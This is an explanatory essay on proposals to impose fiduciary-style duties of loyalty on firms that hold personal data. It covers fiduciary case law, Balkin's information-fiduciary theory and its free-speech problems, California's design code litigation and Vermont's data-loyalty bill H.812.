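# Information fiduciaries: a duty of loyalty for firms that hold personal data and make decisions about people

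## What is a fiduciary, and why apply the idea to personal data?

An information fiduciary is a company that the law would require to act in the interest of the people whose data it holds. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, named the idea. He modeled it on the duties that doctors, lawyers and trustees already owe to the people who rely on them, and he had in mind digital companies such as search engines and social networks. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also American law professors, have proposed a statutory version that they call data loyalty. All three are reacting to American privacy law, which mostly lets a company use personal data as it wishes once a privacy policy has disclosed the use and the user has clicked "agree".

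Fiduciary law is far older than the internet and stricter than the everyday word "trustworthy" suggests. Privacy reformers are drawn to it in large part because it is strict.

### What makes a relationship fiduciary

A fiduciary is a person or firm that the law requires to act for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary, because the beneficiary depends on it. The plainest case is a trust. When a parent dies and leaves money in trust for a child, a trustee legally owns the money and manages it for the child, who does not control it. Company directors owe similar duties to their company, and lawyers to their clients.

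People depend on a fiduciary, as they do on the electricity company, but a fiduciary also has discretion, and the beneficiary is badly placed to check how the fiduciary uses it. People hire lawyers because they don't know the law, so they can't tell good advice from advice that happens to suit the lawyer. A longer contract would not help much, because nobody can write down beforehand what a surgeon should do on finding something unexpected. Economists call this an agency problem. In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) places it at the core of every fiduciary relationship and uses it to explain why the same doctrines recur and why their details differ between relationships. For instance, a lawyer takes instructions from the client, including unwise ones, while the trustee of a small child's money does not take instructions from the child.

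Lawyers disagree about which element of a fiduciary relationship matters most. The legal theorist Paul Miller bases his account on power. He defines a fiduciary as someone who exercises "discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another" (quoted in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews). English courts emphasise an undertaking. Under their standard formula, which the barristers Hartshorn and Cooper (2025) repeat in *Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commission Payments in Car Finance Cases*, a fiduciary has undertaken to act for someone else in circumstances that create trust and confidence. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) that the person must consciously take on responsibility for another's property or affairs, and must know, or ought to realise, that the other expects loyalty in return.

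The two accounts give the same answer for a trustee, because a trustee holds the power and has agreed to take it on, but they may well give different answers for a search engine.

### Loyalty, care and confidentiality

The duty of loyalty is the duty to put the beneficiary's interest first and not to profit at the beneficiary's expense. In the United States, for example, the Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*, a section of the state's trust code, requires a trustee to run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". The duty of care is the duty to act with reasonable competence and caution. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient has been careless, while one who picks an implant because the manufacturer pays a bonus for it has been disloyal, even if the operation goes perfectly.

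Courts treat loyalty as the mark of a fiduciary. Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, but so do motorists and plumbers.

The duty of confidentiality requires a fiduciary not to disclose or misuse what they learn through the relationship. A lawyer who learns that a client is about to buy a field and quietly buys it first has broken this duty, even if the lawyer told no one.

Legal systems disagree about whether doctors are fiduciaries. Canadian courts treat them as fiduciaries, but Australia's High Court declined to do so in *Breen v Williams*, partly because patients could already sue in contract and for negligence, and partly because a doctor does not represent a patient as a trustee represents a beneficiary. This disagreement weakens the argument that Facebook should owe fiduciary duties because doctors do.

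### Arm's-length dealing

Most commercial dealing, by contrast, is at arm's length, meaning each side may look after its own interest. For example, customers don't expect a shop to tell them that the shop next door is cheaper.

*Hopcraft* concerned the limits of fiduciary duty. In the usual British car purchase, the customer picks a car and agrees a price, and the dealer then presents a hire-purchase offer on behalf of a lender, which pays the dealer a commission. The customers who sued either did not know about the commission or knew only that there might be one, of unstated size. They argued that the dealer was their fiduciary and the commission was a bribe or a secret profit. The Court of Appeal agreed.

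The Supreme Court held that the dealer owed the customer no fiduciary duty. In its view, the customer, the dealer and the lender were each plainly pursuing their own interests, and a dealer who offers to find a suitable loan is not offering to give up its own profit on the sale. The law firm Trethowans, in *Fiduciary Duties in Motor Finance* (2025), highlighted the judges' comparison with a wine waiter, who does not promise loyalty to the diner by recommending a wine.

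### Conflicts, profits and consent

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to avoid any position in which its own interest conflicts with the beneficiary's, and it forbids the fiduciary to profit from its role. Lawyers call breaches of these rules self-dealing, meaning the use of a position of trust for one's own gain.

Neither rule depends on proof of bad faith. If a trustee buys a house from the trust, even at a fair price, the beneficiary can have the sale undone under the Maine code unless the terms of the trust allowed it, a court approved it or the beneficiary agreed to it. There are also exceptions for late claims and for contracts made before the trusteeship. The code presumes a conflict if the buyer is the trustee's spouse, child, sibling, parent or lawyer. The Maine Legislature's *Damages in absence of breach*, another section of the code, requires trustees to hand over any profit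 they make from running the trust, even if they have done nothing wrong.

A duty of loyalty still allows trustees to take reasonable pay. They may also put trust money into a fund that they manage for a separate fee, if the investment is prudent and they report each year how the fee is calculated. Legislators have evidently been willing to accept some conflicts of interest, provided that the beneficiary can see them.

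The beneficiary's consent generally releases a fiduciary from both rules, but only if the beneficiary knows all the material facts. A warning that there "may" be a commission doesn't meet this standard. Even full disclosure may not be enough, because a patient who learns that the surgeon owns shares in the implant company still can't tell whether the implant is the right one. Valsan, in *Fiduciary Disclosure and Informed Consent*, argues that a conflict continues to make the fiduciary's judgment less reliable after the beneficiary consents to it, so the law should require more care from the fiduciary from then on.

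### Giving up the profit

Ordinary damages compensate victims for their losses, but fiduciary law can go further and take the wrongdoer's gains. In a recent English case, three men appointed to pursue a lucrative business opportunity for others took it for themselves. Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), a note from a group of London barristers, puts their earnings at around $170m. The trial judge ordered them to hand over this sum, less 25% for their work.

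On appeal, the men asked for a gentler test that would let them keep any profit they could have made without a breach of duty. In *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), all seven UK Supreme Court judges refused, for differing reasons. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, explained the existing rule as a deterrent. The profit belongs to the beneficiary from the moment the fiduciary makes it, and the rule works because the fiduciary knows there is no way to keep the money. If fiduciaries could argue afterwards that they would have made the same sum honestly, the temptation would return.

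Lord Leggatt preferred another formulation, which is more useful for thinking about personal data. On his account, a fiduciary must not use property, information or opportunities belonging to the beneficiary for the fiduciary's own benefit or for any unauthorised purpose. Privacy reformers want to say something similar about a company that learns someone's habits in order to serve them and then uses that knowledge to sell to them. The difficulty is with the word "belonging", because a record of someone's clicks made by the company's own servers is not obviously that person's property.

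American courts can also order wrongdoers to give up their profits when nobody has lost money. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a penny-stock fraudster argued that he should not have to give up more than $4.1 million because the regulator had not shown that investors lost anything. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the regulator did not have to show this. The case involved no fiduciary, but Justice Gorsuch based the opinion on old principles of equity, the body of law from which fiduciary duties also come, and drew on state cases. In one from Kentucky, a man ran a cave as a tourist attraction, and about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour received a third of the profits, although he could not enter the cave from his own land. In another, from California, tenants who had permission to plough beet tops into the soil sold them as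 cattle feed, and had to pay the landlord the proceeds although the landlord had lost nothing.

This matters for data because people whose data a firm has misused can rarely show that they lost money. They would not have to if the law measured the wrong by the firm's gain. But the remedy is available only to someone whose legally protected interest the defendant has invaded, so a law would first have to give users such an interest, and a duty of loyalty is one way to do that. A court would also have to work out what share of the profit to award. The Kentucky court could use the boundary between two farms, but a social network's advertising profits have no comparable boundary.

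### Why notice and choice is said to fail

American privacy law instead adopted an approach known as notice and choice, under which a firm may do what its privacy policy says once the user has agreed. This requires much less of the firm than a trustee's duty to obtain consent, because the policy only has to mention the practice somewhere, and no one has to make sure that the user understands it.

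The most familiar complaint is that people do not read these documents. Marcus Johnson, one of the customers in *Hopcraft*, read none of the papers the dealer gave him, even though he was borrowing money to buy a car. One customer's behaviour is weak evidence about everyone else's, but the judges' response is more informative. Although they counted his failure to read against him, they doubted how far a lender could reasonably expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand such papers, and noted that the relevant passages were not prominent. If that is so for a car loan, it is hard to expect more of someone installing a weather app.

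Reading the papers would not have protected him either, because they gave the impression that the dealer was choosing among "a select panel of lenders", when one lender, FirstRand, had a right of first refusal. The undisclosed commission FirstRand paid the dealer was 25% of the sum the customer borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit.

Privacy policies have a further problem that loan papers mostly lack, because it is hard for anyone to foresee how the data will later be used. Google's engineers first used the data people left behind while searching to improve the search engine. The company began using it to target advertisements only later, when investors were impatient for revenue. Marketers have also sorted people into categories such as rape survivors and parents of dead children in order to sell them things. It is hard to see what people could have read when they handed over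 their data that would have prepared them for these uses.

A user who refuses a firm's terms usually has to do without the service, which is hard when the service is email, maps or a phone's operating system. The firm also designs the screen on which the user decides, and it chooses the default option, which people tend to keep.

One argument for notice and choice is that people differ in how much they care about their data, and the system lets those who don't mind sharing it do so without a regulator deciding what is good for them. This argument holds only to the extent that people's choices are real.

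### The analogy, and its first weak point

The argument for applying the idea to personal data is an analogy with doctors and lawyers. People type into a search engine the symptoms they would otherwise describe to a doctor and the debts they would otherwise discuss with a lawyer. The company decides, out of their sight, what to infer from this, what to show them and whom to sell their attention to. It knows a great deal about them, and they know next to nothing about what it does. The relationship therefore has the same dependence, discretion and unequal knowledge that made doctors and lawyers fiduciaries. On this view, it is odd that a search engine may sell information about a person's worries to a drug company when a doctor may not.

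Users did not hire Google or TikTok to act for them, as patients hire doctors and clients hire lawyers. They took up a service, usually a free one, from a business that was visibly trying to make money. Under the English test, that is almost enough to rule out a fiduciary duty. The judges in *Hopcraft* thought it normally inappropriate to expect a commercial party to put its own interests second, and held that the mere ability to influence someone's decision does not create a duty to give them disinterested advice. They accepted that customers might trust a dealer to find them a good loan, but said this was not the kind of trust that creates a fiduciary duty. The car buyers, like users of online services, knew less than the firms they dealt with, but this did not make the dealers fiduciaries.

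Defenders of the analogy can answer that English courts are more cautious here than American or Canadian ones, and that even English courts regard the list of fiduciary relationships as open. They can also point out that technology firms encourage people to confide in them and then describe the relationship to regulators as an arm's-length bargain. The dealers in *Hopcraft* had given no assurance that they were setting their own interests aside, and defenders might say that technology firms have given one. This seems a stretch, because a firm that says "We care about your privacy" has not promised to put its users' interests before its own.

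A legislature can impose the duty by statute on firms that never volunteered for it. The fiduciary analogy then becomes a reason to create the duty, rather than evidence that users already have a fiduciary who is failing them, and other remedies could serve the same purpose. Johnson, for example, lost on the fiduciary argument but won under a consumer-credit statute that lets courts reopen unfair lending relationships. The court awarded him the whole commission, with interest, although nobody had owed him a duty of loyalty.

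## What would Balkin's information fiduciary owe, and could the duty survive a free-speech challenge?

Balkin, a free-speech scholar, came to fiduciary law because of a free-speech problem. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. American courts have sometimes applied it to laws that restrict what companies do with personal data, on the view that passing on information is a form of speech. Yet doctors and lawyers face strict limits on what they may do with their clients' information, and hardly anyone thinks those limits are unconstitutional. Balkin wanted limits on how search engines and social networks use personal data to be treated as constitutional too.

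### How the idea developed

The idea predates Balkin. In 2001 the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr argued that companies providing internet services might, in some circumstances, owe fiduciary duties to their users. A few years later the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove proposed something similar in a book. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove complains that Balkin's critics ignored this earlier work and took the idea "far too literally". He wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law to privacy.

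Balkin first presented the concept in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), as something he used in class to explain what is at stake when free speech and privacy conflict. He made the full argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), an article in the *UC Davis Law Review*. That October, he and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, presented the idea to general readers in *The Atlantic*. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), they asked why Google and Facebook may do things with people's information that doctors and lawyers may not. In 2018, senators used the idea in a bill, the Data Care Act. Balkin restated the theory in an essay, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). A law blog post, barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), reproduces the essay's abstract.

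Over those six years, Balkin's account of the duties changed less than his account of how a company would come to owe them. In 2014 he thought that judges might recognise the duty or legislatures might enact it. Harold Feld, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, observed in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no court had yet found an information fiduciary under judge-made law. Balkin also admitted that legislatures and courts would struggle to draw lines among so many kinds of online service. He therefore took up Zittrain's suggestion that the government offer tax breaks or legal immunity to companies that volunteer for the role.

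The *Atlantic* article turned this into a "grand bargain". Congress would pass a Digital Millennium Privacy Act, modelled on the 1998 copyright statute, which protects websites that follow its rules from liability for their users' infringements. A company that signed up would promise to keep data secure, disclose breaches, avoid using data to discriminate unfairly or abuse its users' trust, and share data only with firms that accepted similar rules. In return, federal law would override a wide range of state and local laws that the company would otherwise face. A company that refused would carry on as before. *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (Balkin, 2016) extended the offer to companies that use algorithms in finance, marketing and hiring.

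David Pozen, a Columbia law professor and one of Balkin's main critics, told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the public would get a deal in which companies agree not to behave like con artists and the government relieves them of liability under state law. That description is a little unfair, because the companies would also take on security and disclosure rules. But his complaint has grown stronger since 2016, because many states have passed general privacy laws that such a deal might now override.

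By 2020 Balkin was asking more of platforms and offering them a different benefit in return. Federal law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Balkin regards much of this protection as a subsidy that the First Amendment doesn't require, so he thinks the government may attach conditions to it. To keep it, platforms would have to accept fiduciary duties, let applications that accept the same duties connect to theirs, and open their algorithms to regulators. This offer is much harder to refuse, because a social network could do without a tax break but could hardly survive being liable for every post.

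### What the company would owe

*Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020), a reply to Balkin's critics, quotes his definition of an information fiduciary as someone who "has taken on special duties" about information because of a relationship. The phrase "taken on" recalls the undertaking that English courts look for, which online companies have seldom given explicitly. Balkin answers that they invite the trust from which the duties follow. The companies keep their operations secret and encourage people to rely on them, and their users can neither understand nor monitor what happens to the data.

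Balkin's information fiduciary would owe the usual fiduciary duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. The central rule in his 2014 version is that a company may not use personal information against its users' interests, even if it never promised this in a contract. At present, users are often protected only by the terms of service, which the company can rewrite after giving notice. A fiduciary duty would still apply after such a change. However, Balkin leaves open how far users could waive the duty by consenting. If they could waive it easily, companies could go back to relying on notice and choice.

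The duties must also "run with the data". Suppose a running app passes its users' routes to a mapping firm, which wants to sell them to an insurer. The app would first have to make sure that the mapping firm was equally trustworthy and legally bound by the same three duties. The mapping firm would have to do the same with the insurer, which could not use a runner's missed weeks against her. Data brokers would find it hard to stay in business, because they sell to buyers with no obligations to the people the data describes. Under a roughly similar rule in trust law, beneficiaries can often recover property from someone who received it knowing that the trustee had no right to hand it over.

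Balkin decides whether a company owes fiduciary duties by looking at the service it offers, the trust it invites and the dependence it creates. A small company can therefore be a fiduciary, and neither large size nor a single feature, such as a search box, is enough to make a company one. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) distinguished social media companies, which he argued should be fiduciaries toward their users, from basic internet services, which he argued should be open to everyone.

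The 2020 restatement extends the duty to anyone whose data a company collects in the course of its business. This would include people who have never used the service, such as someone whose number is in a friend's uploaded address book. They need protection at least as much as users do, but they have not trusted the company with anything, so the comparison with patients and clients does not explain why the company owes them loyalty.

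### Why it would owe less than a doctor

Balkin thinks the law should fit a company's duties to its service and to the kind of dependence it encourages, so he would not hold Facebook to the standard of a paediatrician or a psychotherapist. Online companies depend on trade secrets, so their duty to explain what they do might be weaker, and the limits on self-dealing might differ too.

This last concession is large because a company that depends on targeted advertising could not survive under the trustee's rule on profits. Balkin therefore has to relax the rule or abolish the business. Yet he also expects the fiduciary model to "transform existing business models" and maintains that it is compatible with managers' duties to shareholders. The more he relaxes the rule against self-dealing, the less reason a company has to change.

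The concession leaves a test of betrayal, and Balkin calls a company that fails it a "con artist." A con artist wins someone's trust, uses it to obtain something, and then turns that thing against them. A social network that notices a user's interest in running and shows her shoe advertisements has not done this. One that infers she is trying to give up gambling, and sells a casino the chance to advertise to her on the evening she is most likely to relapse, plainly has. Fraud law would probably not cover the second company, because it told her no lies, so the test adds something. But it helps much less with a feed that keeps her scrolling an hour longer than she meant to, because she chose what to click on, even though the company also wanted her to stay.

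Dobkin's *Information Fiduciaries in Practice* (2018) made Balkin's idea more specific by proposing bans on manipulation and discrimination and limits on sharing data with third parties.

### The route past the pancake house

In the best-known illustration, from the *Atlantic* passage that Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?* reproduces, Balkin and Zittrain imagine a traveller driving from an airport to a meeting. They write that Google Maps should not recommend a drive past an IHOP, a pancake restaurant, as the "best route" "simply because IHOP gave it $20".

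As worded, the example covers only an app that calls a route the best when its only reason for choosing it is a payment. IHOP may still pay to have its logo on the map, and the app may send people past an IHOP if that is the quickest way. The example also wouldn't cover a route labelled "sponsored", because the app would no longer be passing off an advertisement as advice.

The case is harder if two routes take the same time and the $20 decides between them. The phrase "simply because" seems to cover this, since the money is the whole reason for the choice, but the driver has lost nothing. A trustee who did the equivalent would be in breach and would have to give up the $20. The answer is less clear under the con-artist test, because it is hard to say that the app has used anything against the driver. Even in the original example, the driver may lose only a few minutes. Nobody would sue over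 that, although a company could earn a good deal by wasting a few minutes of many people's time.

The example also has little to do with personal data. The app needs to know the driver's location and destination, but nothing about her that anyone would call sensitive. The problem is the advice. Balkin and Zittrain say this worries them as much as leaks do, because a company's ideology, or its relationship with people who have money or political agendas, can warp the information it gives without anyone noticing. One commenter on the Techdirt article thought the market would solve the problem because drivers would switch to another map. Another replied, more convincingly, that they wouldn't if the change was too subtle to see.

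In Balkin and Zittrain's other example, Mark Zuckerberg favours the Democrat in an election. They say Facebook should not use its data to remind Democratic users to vote while leaving out the people it expects to vote Republican. Most readers will find selective reminders more alarming than a detour to a pancake house, but they are also much harder to forbid under the First Amendment.

### Why data laws meet the First Amendment

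Courts first ask whether a law restricts speech, and then whether the restriction depends on what the speech is about. If it does, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A law that restricts speech regardless of its content faces an easier test.

The leading privacy case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used the records to plan sales visits. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. People often cite the case as holding that using data is speech. The majority came close to holding this, and remarked that creating and passing on information counts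 as speech, but it rested its decision on the law's singling out one purpose and one group of speakers. Researchers, for example, could still get the records. The majority added that a broader confidentiality statute, which allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, would have been a different case.

So *Sorrell* threatens a law that singles out marketers more than it threatens a general duty of confidentiality. It still worries privacy lawyers, as does *US West v. FCC* (1999), in which a federal appeals court threw out rules that made telephone companies get customers' permission before using their calling records for marketing. Feld, in Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries*, treats both cases as the obstacle Balkin's theory is meant to get around.

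### The argument from the professions

Balkin compares two people who know the same secret. A stranger who learns that a man has a drinking problem may well have a constitutional right to tell others. The man's doctor has no such right, and he can sue her if she tells a newspaper or uses the knowledge to enrich herself at his expense. The difference lies in her relationship with him, so the state may enforce duties about information that arise from some relationships, even if it could not impose them on the public at large.

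Balkin then argues that the list of such relationships is still open. Some professions and fiduciary duties arose long after the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791, so the test has to be the nature of the relationship rather than the age of the profession. He thinks many online services resemble medicine and law in this respect. If he is right, the state may hold those services to duties that suit the trust they invite, and they have no general right to use sensitive data to their users' disadvantage. He concludes only that the First Amendment permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries than of other people.

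On this account, society must first decide who is a fiduciary, and First Amendment protection then adjusts to that decision. One worry is that a legislature could restrict anyone's freedom of speech by relabelling them, for instance by declaring newspapers the fiduciaries of their readers. Balkin's safeguard is the comparison with the professions, but it would offer little protection unless judges applied it strictly.

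Balkin also uses the fiduciary relationship to argue for limits on government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police can often obtain information that a person has given to a company without a warrant. Balkin would exempt information given to a fiduciary, because people may reasonably expect a fiduciary not to betray them. The Court moved partway toward this result in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a long record of a mobile phone's movements but did not rely on fiduciary law.

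Critics focus on Balkin's extension of fiduciary duties from doctors to platforms. In *The Relationships between Speech and Conduct*, Bambauer (2016) thought his attention to relationships could explain puzzles in free-speech law well beyond fiduciaries, but saw only limited consequences for internet services. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Pozen summarised their critique in the LPE Project's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They doubt that calling platforms fiduciaries would help a statute survive before the present Supreme Court. They also point out that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that the company classifies their interests and traits, whereas a fiduciary's client understands and approves the main terms of the relationship. Feld reviewed the cases and found no clear constitutional advantage for the fiduciary approach over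 an ordinary privacy statute, but he values it as a guide to writing one.

### Professional speech after *NIFLA* and *Chiles*

Since Balkin's article, the Supreme Court has become more protective of what professionals say. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. Several lower courts had held that states could regulate "professional speech" more freely than other speech. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, refused to recognise professional speech as a separate category. In an article also called *NIFLA v. Becerra*, two lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, ranked the ruling among the most important First Amendment decisions in a generation.

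The *NIFLA* majority left room for rules on professional conduct that burden speech only incidentally, and gave malpractice law as an example. Malpractice law was also Balkin's main example, because it includes the duty not to misuse a client's secrets. On this reading, his premise survives *NIFLA*, but his argument is harder to extend. The decision would have defeated his argument if he had claimed that professionals have weaker speech rights and that platforms should have them too.

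*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) left states less room to regulate professional speech. Colorado forbids licensed therapists to try to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban. The lower courts upheld it as a rule about professional conduct, but on 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, eight to one. According to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, Justice Gorsuch rejected the state's claim that it was burdening speech only incidentally, and found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to talk therapy. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny rather than striking the law down itself, but strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

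Critics think the ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* does wide damage. A commentator in the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the Court treated a health professional's words as protected opinion rather than part of treatment. For Balkin's purposes the ruling is narrower. *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (Mauler and Osorio, 2026), which welcomed the decision, noted that Justice Gorsuch called the question "a narrow one". Justice Kagan agreed with him because the law "regulates speech based on viewpoint", according to her concurrence, quoted in Reason's *Why SCOTUS Ruled 8–1 Against Colorado's 'Conversion Therapy' Ban* (2026). A doctor's duty of confidentiality does not depend on viewpoint, since she must keep quiet about the patient's illness whatever she thinks of it.

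An information-fiduciary law would therefore be safest from a free-speech challenge where it restricts what a company does with people's data without their knowledge, and more vulnerable where it restricts what the company tells them. A ban on the pancake house route falls in the second group but would probably survive, because courts don't protect misleading commercial speech and presenting a paid route as the best one is misleading. A regulator might be able to stop the practice without a fiduciary statute.

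The duty would be hard to defend if applied to the election reminder, because a company that reminds only one party's supporters to vote is engaging in politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in its main feed, and that the government may not intervene to produce a balance it prefers. Balkin could answer that the company's wrong is using data that people supplied for another purpose. That argument might succeed, but the rule would then have to apply equally to a company that used the data to remind everybody.

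### California's "best interests" rule

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which covers online businesses that children are likely to use, is the nearest thing to a live test of a loyalty duty. The act restricts profiling children by default, collecting more data than the service needs, and reusing data for a new purpose. A business can avoid each limit by showing a compelling reason why the practice is in "the best interests of children". The act also forbids uses of a child's data that the business knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Negligent violations can cost up to $2,500 per child and intentional ones up to $7,500.

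NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the act took effect, and a federal judge blocked all of it in 2023. The following year the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld only part of that order. It mainly kept the block on a duty to write reports on risks to children, because it thought that duty likely to violate the First Amendment. The judge then blocked the whole act a second time, and on 12 March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the same three appeal judges again narrowed the order. The limits on data use and a ban on manipulative design stayed blocked, but on grounds of vagueness. A law must tell people of ordinary intelligence what it forbids, and courts apply this rule more strictly when speech is at stake.

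The free-speech challenge to the data-use rules had gone badly. Even the judge who blocked the act twice thought NetChoice would probably fail to show that these rules violated the First Amendment across the board. California had never called the businesses fiduciaries, which lends some support to Feld's view that an ordinary privacy statute does about as well without the label. The evidence is limited, though, because an individual company could still argue that a rule violates its own rights.

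The case also gave drafters a reason to cover many kinds of business. Since *Moody*, a challenger seeking to strike down an entire law must examine the full range of its applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. California's lawyers pointed out that children can also use Lyft, Venmo and Peloton, and NetChoice had no good answer. A fiduciary statute that covered ride-hailing and payment apps would be harder to strike down entirely than one aimed at social networks. This breadth fits poorly with Balkin's advice against a one-size-fits-all approach, but sorting services by the kind of trust they invite might bring a law closer to sorting them by their content.

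Vagueness is the more serious problem for Balkin. California argued that judges already decide what is in a child's best interests when parents divorce. The Ninth Circuit replied that a family judge looks at one child and a full record, whereas a business would have to decide in advance what is good for every child who might use its product. The judges also asked whether "materially detrimental" covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. A platform that must not use data against its users' interests would face much the same questions. A trustee can cope with an open-ended duty because there are only a few beneficiaries, a document stating the trust's purposes, and centuries of decided cases. A reader commenting on the Techdirt article had already objected that the phrase "against our interests" was far too vague, and asked what custom anyone would consult to learn what an information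 fiduciary must do.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warned that other states' codes use the same terms and may now face challenges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the terms. EPIC added that California could easily delete "best interests", which appears only in the exceptions. The case is back before the district judge. Some of the act can now take effect, but several of its most consequential provisions cannot, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). Deleting "best interests" might well save the act, because the specific limits on profiling and collection would remain.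 A fiduciary statute could not be repaired so easily, because acting in the beneficiary's interest is the whole duty.

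## How can loyalty become rules that a court could apply?

A judge can enforce a duty to act in users' interests only if she can tell when a company has broken it. *Legislating Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) advises lawmakers to write one general duty of loyalty and then add narrower duties for situations where companies have the most to gain by serving themselves. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) turns that advice into a model statute for American states.

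In January 2026 Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, introduced most of the model as a bill, H.812. The official 59-page text, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to data loyalty* (2026), is the fullest version of the idea in legislative form. The bill went to the House commerce committee on 29 January and died there, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *An act relating to data loyalty* (2026).

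### A duty without a fiduciary

Richards and Hartzog's statute places the duty on almost any company that decides why and how to collect or use personal data. They do not have to show, as Balkin does, that a search engine is enough like a doctor to owe similar duties. H.812 calls such a company a "covered entity". A "trusting party" is anyone who entrusts it with personal data and "mediated experiences", which are roughly the things people see and do through its screens. The company need not have any special expertise or have promised anything, so even a supermarket with an app would owe the duty.

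The duty is also much less strict than a trustee's. A trustee must hand over even an honest profit, but a company bound by data loyalty may pursue its own interests until they conflict with its users' interests. Richards and colleagues describe this as a negative duty not to betray people, rather than a positive duty to promote their good.

Data loyalty goes further than Balkin's proposal in how it treats design and consent. Balkin's central rule forbids using personal information against users' interests. That rule could miss a company that hides its "cancel" button behind four menus, because the company may not be using any personal information to do so. Richards and Hartzog's duty covers the design of technology as well as the handling of data. Balkin also left open how far users could waive their protection, while Richards and colleagues give consent no weight in deciding whether a practice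 is loyal. They compare this to food safety law, under which shoppers can't agree to buy unsafe food.

The general duty protects fewer people than Balkin's 2020 version, which covers anyone whose data a company collects. Under the general duty, a data broker that buys a woman's address from someone else owes her no loyalty because it has no relationship with her. Richards and colleagues accept that lawmakers would need additional rules for such companies.

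### Best interests, not obedience

Richards and Hartzog think online companies should behave less like a lawyer taking instructions and more like a trustee, who may refuse to spend a teenager's inheritance on a sports car. Instructions are good evidence of what people want only if they understand the options, and online the company writes the options. If loyalty meant obedience, a click on "accept all" would count as an instruction, and the law would again rely on notice and choice.

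The two standards often give the same result. A company that secretly keeps a photo after the user has deleted it is disloyal under both. The results differ when a user deletes an email by mistake. An obedient company would erase it at once, while a company acting in the user's best interests might keep it for a few days in case she wanted it back.

Richards and Hartzog admit that this choice is paternalistic. Some people like advertisements based on their browsing, and a best-interests rule may take that option away. They reply that clear, informed wishes will rarely conflict with best interests, because most people have no specific intention about their data. This reply is persuasive about how long a company keeps location records, but less so about how people spend their evenings, since many know exactly what they are doing when they watch three hours of videos.

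No company can work out the best interests of each of its millions of users. The statute therefore sets the standard by the interests of a "reasonable trusting party", an imaginary ordinary person, and treats users as a group.

### The general duty

The size of the duty depends on the user's "exposure", meaning how vulnerable she has made herself by trusting the company. Under H.812, exposure depends on what the company knows about her, what choices it gives her, and how much she can see of what it does. The company must also consider how long the relationship has lasted and how sensitive the data is.

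Exposure is meant to stop the duty from expanding into every part of life. In an example from Richards and colleagues, Google doesn't have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, because that has nothing to do with the relationship, but a dental health app might have to, depending on what it does and has promised. Neither may sell its users' data to an insurer who might use it against them.

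Under the test for disloyalty, a practice conflicts with users' best interests when it produces "a disproportionate allocation of benefits" in the company's favour, compared with the "individual and collective risk" that it creates for users. For example, a shopping app might offer a $5 coupon in return for a year of continuous location records. The company could use or sell the records many times, while the user would get $5 and a risk of stalking, profiling and data theft. A map app that uses a person's location only to give directions would pass the test easily.

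The bill's list of risks includes physical injury, lost money, manipulation, discrimination, annoyance and lost time. Collective risk extends the list to harms that are hard to see in any one person's case, such as damage to public debate. Almost every app poses at least one of these risks, so a court would have to decide most cases by weighing them.

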